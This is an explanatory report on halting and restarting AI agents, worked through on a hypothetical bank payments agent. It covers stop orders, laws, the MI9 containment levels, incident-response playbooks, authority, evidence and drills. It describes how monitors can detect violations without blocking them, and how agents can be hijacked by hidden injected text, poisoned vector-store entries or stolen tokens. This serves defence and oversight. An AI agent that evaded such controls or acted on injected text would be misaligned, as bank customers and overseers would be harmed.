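In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed a marked stop button that any of them had the authority to press, but nobody did, and the man later died. A bank that lets any employee halt an AI agent could have the same problem, so it also needs to name a person on each shift whose job is to decide whether to halt it. Needless stops can also do harm, since a sudden stop can injure people on an escalator and halting an agent can leave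 a bank's customers without their wages.

Governments can also order a stop, which may affect banks that aren't the target. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and the public model returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order.

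The order targeted a group of people but took effect at the model endpoint. A British bank whose agents used the public model would have needed a tested substitute for almost three weeks. Without an identity check, a narrow order can become a broad stop, as it did here and as it would with the example bank's shared service account.

British MPs proposed a still broader emergency power to shut down data centres and AI systems, which was only a proposal when A-Team Insight discussed it in May 2026. It would let the state act when a firm couldn't or wouldn't, but it would not require any bank to build a narrower stop of its own. In the United States, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Perez concludes that US law has not yet settled who may order a running AI system to stop, what evidence they would need or when the system may restart.

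Perez examined 40 laws, standards and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven made the ability to stop AI a binding requirement. None of them fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. A bank could therefore comply with all seven and still delete its queue of waiting payments or restart an agent before anyone had found the fault.

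Perez also studied reports of harm from AI to find out what people would have needed to stop the systems. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified about 1,400 incidents, of which he kept 1,213. In about 80% of those, nobody had stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have done so, the missing element in cases of economic harm was mostly legal or institutional, such as a person with authority to stop the system. In cases involving AI agents, it was mostly technical.

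A payments agent that sends money to the wrong accounts belongs in both groups, so a better switch or a clearer chain of command may not be enough by itself. The 80% includes cases where nobody tried to stop the system, and it may leave out agents that someone stopped before they caused any reported harm, so it is not a failure rate for stop commands. Language models also classified the incidents from written reports, which may not mention a stop that took place.

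### Whether rules should name the means or the result

A regulator could require banks to be able to take specific actions, such as revoking an agent's credentials and freezing its queues. Or it could specify only the result, for example that no payment approved by an agent may go out more than a minute after the order to stop.

Compliance is easier to check when a rule names the means of stopping an AI system. An inspector can ask a bank to revoke a test credential and freeze a test queue without waiting for an emergency. Such tests matter because many organisations don't know whether they have a shutdown process, and a bank can sincerely believe that it meets a general requirement until its first real incident. A common list would also help small banks, which could demand the same features from their suppliers. Perez proposes a similar rule, which would oblige firms to maintain the ability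 to stop an agent at every point where someone can halt it.

However, a list can go out of date, and a bank can follow it without stopping the harm. In 2026, the Model Context Protocol changed how servers handle long-running tasks, so a detailed rule about cancelling them might already have needed an amendment. The example bank could complete every step on the list at its main site while its second site sent the 90 payments. A rule to revoke every credential the agent's work depends on would cut off the payments desk.

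A rule that specifies the result avoids these problems. A bank could use a fence, a separate service account or some method that doesn't exist yet, as long as the payments stop. The rule would also cover routes the bank forgot, because a payment from the second site would still break it.

It is hard to prove that a stop will work, because nobody can observe the result until there is a stop. Zhu and Wang showed that even then a bank sometimes can't tell whether an agent has stopped. A vaguely defined result is also little better than none. For the payments agent, a "safe state" might mean that no payments leave at all, or that the desk's payments continue while the agent's are held. The difference would matter a great deal to a customer waiting to complete a house purchase, but the AI Act doesn't specify which is meant.

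Both approaches also depend on someone noticing the fault, so a bank could have an excellent kill switch and never use it. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji describes a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months because nobody is monitoring it. He calls this a failure of monitoring rather than of the kill switch.

The EU's rule for trading algorithms combines the two approaches and is the best model of the four for payments. It specifies a result (the firm cancels its unexecuted orders immediately) and one necessary means (the firm can trace each order to an algorithm), and leaves the rest of the technology to the firm. A similar rule for payments could require a bank to refuse, within a set time, every payment that a named agent had approved and that had not yet passed the commit point. The bank would have to let other payments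 continue and record who approved each payment. It could show compliance through timed drills, and a supervisor could compare the results between banks.

Such a rule would work less well for leaked data. Data can leave by many more routes than payments can, so the bank may never learn how much has leaked. For leaks, a regulator may instead have to require specific actions, such as revoking the agent's credentials and closing its access to the vector store.

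## In what order to act, worked through on a payments agent

None of the rules for trading, AI systems or models specifies which control a firm should use first. Guidance on incident response comes closer. Much of it consists of playbooks, lists of steps that staff prepare before an emergency, but these differ on where to start.

### What published playbooks put first

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, sets no fixed order. It recommends that firms write criteria for each type of incident in advance, so that staff can choose measures quickly. One criterion is how long a measure can stay in place. Because payments have deadlines, pausing the release queue suits a stop of a few hours, while a substitute for the agent may have to last for weeks.

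The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) for ordinary intrusions at civilian government departments. Staff following them collect evidence, including copies of a machine's memory and disk, while they are still analysing the incident. They then choose from an unranked list of containment steps, such as isolating systems, making forensic copies and replacing keys. They must weigh the harm to services, the time containment will take and its effect on the evidence.

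The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, covers AI agents specifically in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), but the framework's advice on what to do first is inconsistent. Its general table recommends "forensic copies before containment", yet its sample playbooks start with containment. If someone has planted instructions in an agent's configuration, staff take the agent offline and then alert the security team. If a search index contains a suspect item, they remove it before anyone reviews it. If a thief has obtained cloud credentials, they isolate the machine and disable the keys in one step.

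| Guidance | What comes first |
|---|---|
| NIST | Whatever the firm's own criteria select |
| CISA | Evidence, during analysis, and then an unranked list of steps |
| Coalition for Secure AI, general table | Forensic copies |
| Coalition for Secure AI, sample playbooks | Taking the agent offline, removing the item, or isolating the machine and disabling its keys |

The usual advice for dealing with intruders is to preserve evidence first, because shutting down a machine erases its memory. TechTarget, summarising advice from the US agency, adds that a hasty fix can alert attackers, who may change their methods and stay in the network.

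If staff at the example bank spent 15 minutes copying the orchestrator's memory before pausing payments, the agent would approve another 300 payments in that time, worth £1.2 million. Pausing the release queue's consumer erases very little, because the waiting payments, the logs and the orchestrator's memory all stay where they are. Staff can therefore pause the payments, then copy the evidence, and only then take steps that destroy it, such as ending programs or deleting entries.

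### MI9's four levels of containment

An abrupt stop can also do harm. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) warn in *MI9* that stopping a trading agent mid-task may leave positions unhedged. Suppose a broker's agent buys £10 million of shares and is about to sell futures contracts to protect the broker against a fall in price. If operators stop the agent between the two trades, the broker carries the whole risk. With such an agent, operators might do better to start by blocking orders that increase the broker's exposure and allowing those that reduce it.

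The researchers worked in model risk management at Barclays, a British bank, but did not write on its behalf. MI9 is their proposed framework for supervising agents while they run. It has four levels of containment:

1. **Monitoring.** The agent keeps working, but the software records more and asks a person to check high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent finishes its current task and can't start new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
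3. **Tool restriction.** The agent loses some of its tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. **Execution isolation.** The agent runs in a controlled environment where tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

Operators shut down the agent only if these measures fail. At the example bank, the second, third and fourth levels would all prevent new approvals, but none would pause the consumer, so the 90 payments on the release queue would still go out.

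Isolation could also lose work. If a simulated "approve payment" tool reported success, the orchestrator would delete the task from the intake queue even though nobody had repaired the payment. To avoid this, the bank would have to give the isolated agent copies of its tasks.

MI9 treats some agents more strictly than others. It scores twelve capabilities from 0 to 3, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent remembers between sessions), and divides the total by 36. A plausible scoring of the payments agent is 5 for autonomy, 2 for adaptability and 4 for continuity:

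```
agency-risk index = (5 + 2 + 4) / 36 = 0.31
```

That puts the agent in the second-lowest of four tiers, although it approves £80,000 a minute. The index measures how independently an agent can act, which is a poor guide to how much money it can lose. Wang and colleagues also consider context, and in their example table they class a potential loss above $100,000 as high risk. The payments agent could exceed that within two minutes, so the bank should give more weight to context than to the index.

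The evidence for MI9 is weak. Wang and colleagues evaluated it on 1,033 invented scenarios, and Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and graded the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only about 58% of the attempts. Two combinations of existing tools blocked 12% and 2%. These figures can't predict how MI9 would perform on a bank's own agent, but they illustrate that software can detect a violation without preventing it.

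### First moves compared

This comparison of first moves on the payments agent assumes that each move takes effect immediately, the operators do nothing else, and the five payments in flight go out whichever move is chosen.

| First move | Queued payments that still go out | New approvals that go out | Total value | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop token renewal | 90 | 600 on average | £2.76 million | The agent works until its token expires |
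| Disable the model endpoint | 90 | 0 | £360,000 | Other teams may lose the model |
| Refuse the agent at the gateway | 90 | 0 | £360,000 | The agent can't undo its own work |
| Pause the release consumer | 0 | 0 | £0 | Approvals pile up at 20 a minute |
| Revoke the shared service account | 0 | 0 | £0 | The payments desk stops too |

The 600 approvals in the first row come from the half-hour that a 60-minute token has left on average. Pausing the consumer is the best first move against wrong payments, because it holds back as much money as revoking the service account while leaving the desk working. It is also easy to undo after a false alarm.

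Each minute of delay allows another 20 payments, together worth £80,000, to go out. If operators spent ten minutes looking for the cause before pausing anything, 200 more payments would go out, worth £800,000 in total.

The release queue gives operators a little time to stop a wrongly approved payment. If the queue stays at about 90 payments while 20 a minute join and leave it, and the consumer takes the oldest first, each payment waits about 90/20 = 4.5 minutes. Operators can stop the payment by pausing the consumer within that time. The bank could lengthen the wait by holding every approved payment for 15 minutes, which would keep about 300 in the queue. Customers would wait about ten minutes longer, but a payment that joins the back of the intake queue already waits 75 minutes there.

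In practice no move takes effect at once, so the order matters. Suppose pausing the consumer takes 30 seconds, blocking the agent's tools takes 90 seconds, and one operator has to do both. The consumer sends 20 payments a minute until it stops:

```
pause first:  consumer stops after  30 seconds -> 10 payments leave (£40,000)
block first:  consumer stops after 120 seconds -> 40 payments leave (£160,000)
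```

Both orders take two minutes. Pausing first leaves 120 payments on the queue for staff to check instead of 80, but it stops another £120,000 from being paid out. Two operators could start both actions at once.

### Three situations and an order for each

The best order depends on what has gone wrong. The three orders below are untested inferences from how the controls work and from the example's figures.

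Suppose first that the agent has begun to choose wrong sort codes and nobody suspects an attacker. The operators could then act in this order:

1. Pause the release consumer at both sites.
2. Block "correct payment" and "approve payment" in the payment system, and freeze the intake queue so that tasks don't fail repeatedly.
3. Cancel any background tasks at the bank or its suppliers while the agent's credentials still work.
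4. Revoke the agent's access and refresh tokens.
5. Refuse the agent's requests to the model, or disable the endpoint if no other team uses it.

The last two steps can wait because the agent can no longer change any payments by then. If the operators revoked the tokens earlier, they might lose the access they need to cancel unfinished work. Nobody should change the agent's software before step 2 is complete, since Knight Capital made its fault worse by repairing a router that was still receiving orders.

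A stolen token calls for a different first move, because the thief doesn't need the agent. Someone with the token could read customer files through the gateway without adding a single payment to the release queue, and would not notice if the operators shut down the model. The thief who copied Cloudflare's support cases needed less than three and a half minutes. For a suspected theft or hijack, the order would be:

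1. Refuse the agent's identity at the gateway and close its open connections. If the payment system accepts calls that bypass the gateway, refuse the identity there too.
2. Pause the release consumer, in case the thief has already approved payments.
3. Disable the identity at the issuer, so that nobody can obtain a new token with it.
4. Copy the logs and the orchestrator's memory before shutting anything down.
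5. Find every other credential that the agent could read, and revoke those too.
6. Issue new credentials only after closing the thief's way in.

The order above leaves new credentials until last because a thief with a second way in could take those as well. According to TechTarget, the US agency lists pre-emptive credential resets among the common mistakes in incident response. Refusing one identity at the gateway could still alert the thief, but it is a much smaller step than a reset.

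The operators could instead watch the thief for a while before cutting off access. NIST warns that such a delay can be dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems, and it recommends consulting the legal department first. Watching might be worthwhile if the token could only read test data, but it is hard to justify when the token can approve £80,000 of payments a minute.

The same first step works if hidden text has taken over the agent and no token has left the bank, because the orchestrator needs the token for every call. The next step depends on where the text came from. In the sample playbook from the Coalition for Secure AI, staff suspend the session if a user typed the text, recheck or remove the document if the agent retrieved it, and take the agent offline if the text is in its configuration.

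In the third situation, the vector store contains a false entry that the agent has been copying:

1. Pause the release consumer and freeze the intake queue.
2. Make the vector store read-only at both sites, take a snapshot, and then close the store to the agent.
3. Warn the fraud team that some entries may be false.
4. Use the orchestrator's log to find every approval that relied on the false entry, or on a case that the agent wrote after reading it.

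Making the store read-only before the snapshot keeps its contents from changing during the copy. The first step in the coalition's playbook for this situation is to remove the suspect item from the index. That protects later searches but does not affect payments the agent has already approved.

Suppose the false entry arrived at 9 a.m. and the operators paused the consumer at 10 a.m. The agent approved 1,200 payments in that hour. Of these, 90 are on the release queue, five are in flight and 1,105 have been sent. If the log shows that the entry affected 48 approvals spread evenly over the hour, only about four of them are still on the queue. The bank has to try to recover the other 44, worth about £176,000, so it should contact the receiving banks as soon as the trace identifies them. Once the trace is complete, staff can clear the 86 or so unaffected payments on the queue without checking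 each one from scratch.

Operators often won't know at first which situation they face. A reasonable default is to pause the release consumer and refuse the agent's identity at the gateway at the same time. These steps stop wrong payments and block use of a stolen token, and operators can reverse both within minutes. However, staff will need a separate emergency credential to cancel the agent's unfinished work. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that a firm which can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more systems than it needs to. Under that uncertainty, these two narrow steps are better than switching off every agent in the bank.

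### Who may order the stop

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that the incident commander be accountable for the decision to take a model offline, with an AI engineer carrying it out, the legal team advising and the communications team being notified. This arrangement is sensible for a long stop but too slow for the first minute. If the operator on duty needed ten minutes to reach a commander and a lawyer, the delay would cost the same £800,000 as a ten-minute search for the cause.

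The bank could match the authority to the harm that a mistaken stop would do:

| Action | Who may order it |
|---|---|
| Pause the release consumer for up to 30 minutes | An automatic trigger or any operator on duty |
| Refuse the agent at the gateway or block its tools | Any operator on duty |
| Keep the agent off for more than 30 minutes | The incident commander |
| Revoke the service account shared with the desk | The incident commander, after warning the desk |
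| Restart the agent | The incident commander and the head of payments |

NIST recommends that staff be able to choose containment actions by hand. It suggests that firms also consider automating some of these actions, and whether to let outside providers act automatically in certain incidents. Letting the cloud provider act automatically would save time for a bank that runs its agent on a rented cloud, but the contract should specify which services the provider may cut off.

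An automatic pause can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose a real fault makes one payment in ten go to the wrong account and the bank recovers none of that money. Suppose also that only one alarm in twenty is real. The expected loss from ignoring an alarm is then:

```
1/20 x 1/10 x £80,000 = £400 a minute
```

The pause is worthwhile if holding about 90 payments for another minute costs the bank and its customers less than £400. It probably does on an ordinary morning. It may cost more just before a cut-off time, when a short pause could make a house purchase fail, so the trigger might need a higher threshold then. The calculation also leaves out the effect of frequent false alarms on staff, who may start to lift each pause without checking.

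Wang and colleagues take the opposite view in their design of MI9's rule checker. Events arriving out of order can make it miss a violation but never report a false one, because they think halting legitimate work is often the worse mistake. That may be right for shutting down an agent in the middle of a trade, but it is less convincing for a pause before a payment that nobody can recall once it is sent.

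Their example thresholds for an investment bank are still a useful pattern. A trading agent is monitored more closely when it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations. It loses access to tools when it tries to trade an instrument it has no permission for, and is isolated when a position exceeds 150% of its limit. The bank in the payments example could likewise alert staff when the agent changes an unusual share of sort codes, and pause the queue consumer when several receiving banks return payments within a few minutes.

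Another of their examples gives a manager 60 seconds to approve a bank transfer, after which the software reports a violation. Unless the bank holds the transfer during that time, the money may already be gone when the report arrives.

### Evidence to copy once the payments have stopped

Once the consumer is paused, staff can copy the evidence that later steps would destroy. They copy the orchestrator's memory first, because it disappears when the program ends and may contain tasks that aren't in the log yet. They then copy the lists of jobs on both queues, followed by the vector store and the settings of the agent and the gateway.

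Staff also need the model's original responses and the inputs that produced them. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a model generally doesn't give exactly the same output twice for the same input. If investigators kept only the inputs, they could run them again, get correct sort codes and learn little about why the agent chose the wrong ones.

NIST recommends recording the responders' actions and protecting those records from changes. At the bank, one person should write down when each order was given and when it took effect. Otherwise investigators may not be able to tell whether a payment went out because a control failed or because nobody had used it yet. If the bank suspects a theft, it should also keep a full legal record of who handled each piece of evidence, but not every malfunction requires one.

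### Running the payments desk while the agent is off

At 3 payments a minute, the desk would need 500 minutes to clear the 1,500 tasks on the intake queue. If rejected payments kept arriving at 20 a minute, the agent's normal rate, the backlog would grow by 17 a minute, or 1,020 an hour. The bank would need almost seven desks of the same size to keep up.

The desk also has to check the payments held on the release queue. If a check takes as long as a repair, checking the original 90 payments takes 30 minutes. If the operators paused the consumer but let the agent keep approving payments for 15 minutes, the queue would hold 390 payments and checking them would take 130 minutes. The extra checking time is a good reason to block the agent's tools soon after the pause.

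The desk can't do everything, so it should start with the payments that would do the most harm if they were late. Suppose one task in ten is a salary, a house purchase or a payment close to its cut-off time. Those 150 tasks would take 50 minutes. To find them, the bank needs a way to sort the intake queue by deadline and purpose, which it should build before an emergency. Staff also have to remove each finished task from the frozen queue so that it isn't paid twice.

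NIST advises firms to keep their continuity plans consistent with their incident response plans. For the bank, that means working out how many trained people it could add to the desk, and how quickly. If it could double the desk's staff within an hour, the existing staff would finish the 150 urgent tasks before the extra people arrived, and the remaining tasks would take about half as long. If the backlog grows past a certain size, the bank should tell customers that their payments will be late so they can make other arrangements.

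### Restarting in five steps

A restart can repeat the original fault, so the agent should regain its abilities gradually. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with checks and approvals between them. For the payments agent, the dependencies between its parts would lead to five steps.

1. **Clean the data.** Staff find and correct the cause, then restore the vector store from a snapshot taken before the fault. NIST advises checking a backup for signs of the problem before using it.
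2. **Issue new credentials.** The agent gets a new identity, and the bank takes the opportunity to give the consumer a service account of its own, separate from the desk's.
3. **Reconcile the payments.** Staff compare both queues with the payments that the bank and the desk have already sent. They remove duplicates, expired instructions and payments that customers have since made another way.
4. **Run the agent read-only.** The agent recommends corrections while the desk makes its own, and staff compare the two.
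5. **Release payments in small batches.** Staff let a few payments through, check them, and then increase the number.

The order prevents one step from spoiling another. If the agent got its new credentials before staff had cleaned the vector store, it could read the false entry again. If the consumer restarted before the reconciliation, it could send payments twice. If a supplier's service does not respond and the bank still cannot tell whether the old agent has stopped, the old identity has to stay blocked at the payment system throughout the restart.

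The read-only step needs to cover enough payments to show whether the agent is still making errors. The desk could compare 300 recommendations with its own corrections in 100 minutes. If the agent were still getting 1% of payments wrong, there would be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that all 300 were right, so the test would probably reveal the fault. It could easily miss a rarer one. At full speed, an agent with even a 1% error rate would send one wrong payment every five minutes. The sample should include payments like the ones the agent got wrong, because an ordinary sample may contain very few of them.

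For the last step, staff might release 5 of the 90 held payments, then 15, then the remaining 70. After each batch they would check that every payment had gone out once and to the right account. The agent could then restart at 2 payments a minute, a tenth of its full speed, and would approve 60 payments worth £240,000 in the first half-hour. CISA suggests an independent test or review to confirm that operations are back to normal. At the bank, people who had not worked on the repair could do this before the agent returned to 20 a minute.

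### Rehearsing the stop and the restart

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that teams talk through a scenario every quarter and run hands-on drills to test containment and measure response times. Teams can discover in discussion that nobody knows who is allowed to pause the consumer, but they need a drill to find out how long the pause takes.

The bank could run the drill on a full copy of its payments system, connected to a simulation of Faster Payments. It would load 1,500 test tasks into the intake queue and 90 test payments into the release queue, then introduce a fault without telling the operators which of the three situations it was. An observer would record when the alarm sounded, when someone gave the order, when each control took effect and when the last payment left.

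Suppose staff take three minutes after the alarm to order the pause, and the pause takes another 30 seconds to take effect. In that time 70 payments leave the release queue, 60 of them while staff are deciding. The bank would gain much more from clearer authority or an automatic trigger than from faster software. If the pause itself took five minutes, faster software would help more.

Kovrr suggests ending an exercise by asking which control stopped the agent, which record shows what it did, who classified the incident and how quickly, and what the firm could reverse. These are good questions, but Kovrr also claims that stopping an agent is "a solved problem", which Khan's tests of cancel commands contradict. The drill should therefore count payments at the simulated Faster Payments connection and ignore the control panel.

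Later drills should remove something the operators rely on. The incident commander might be on a flight, the gateway might not respond, or the second site might start its own consumer halfway through. NIST recommends involving important suppliers, so the bank could test whether the firm that investigates its missing payments answers a cancel request at night. One drill a year should continue through the restart with full queues and a backlog of several hours, a kind of load RBS's test lacked.
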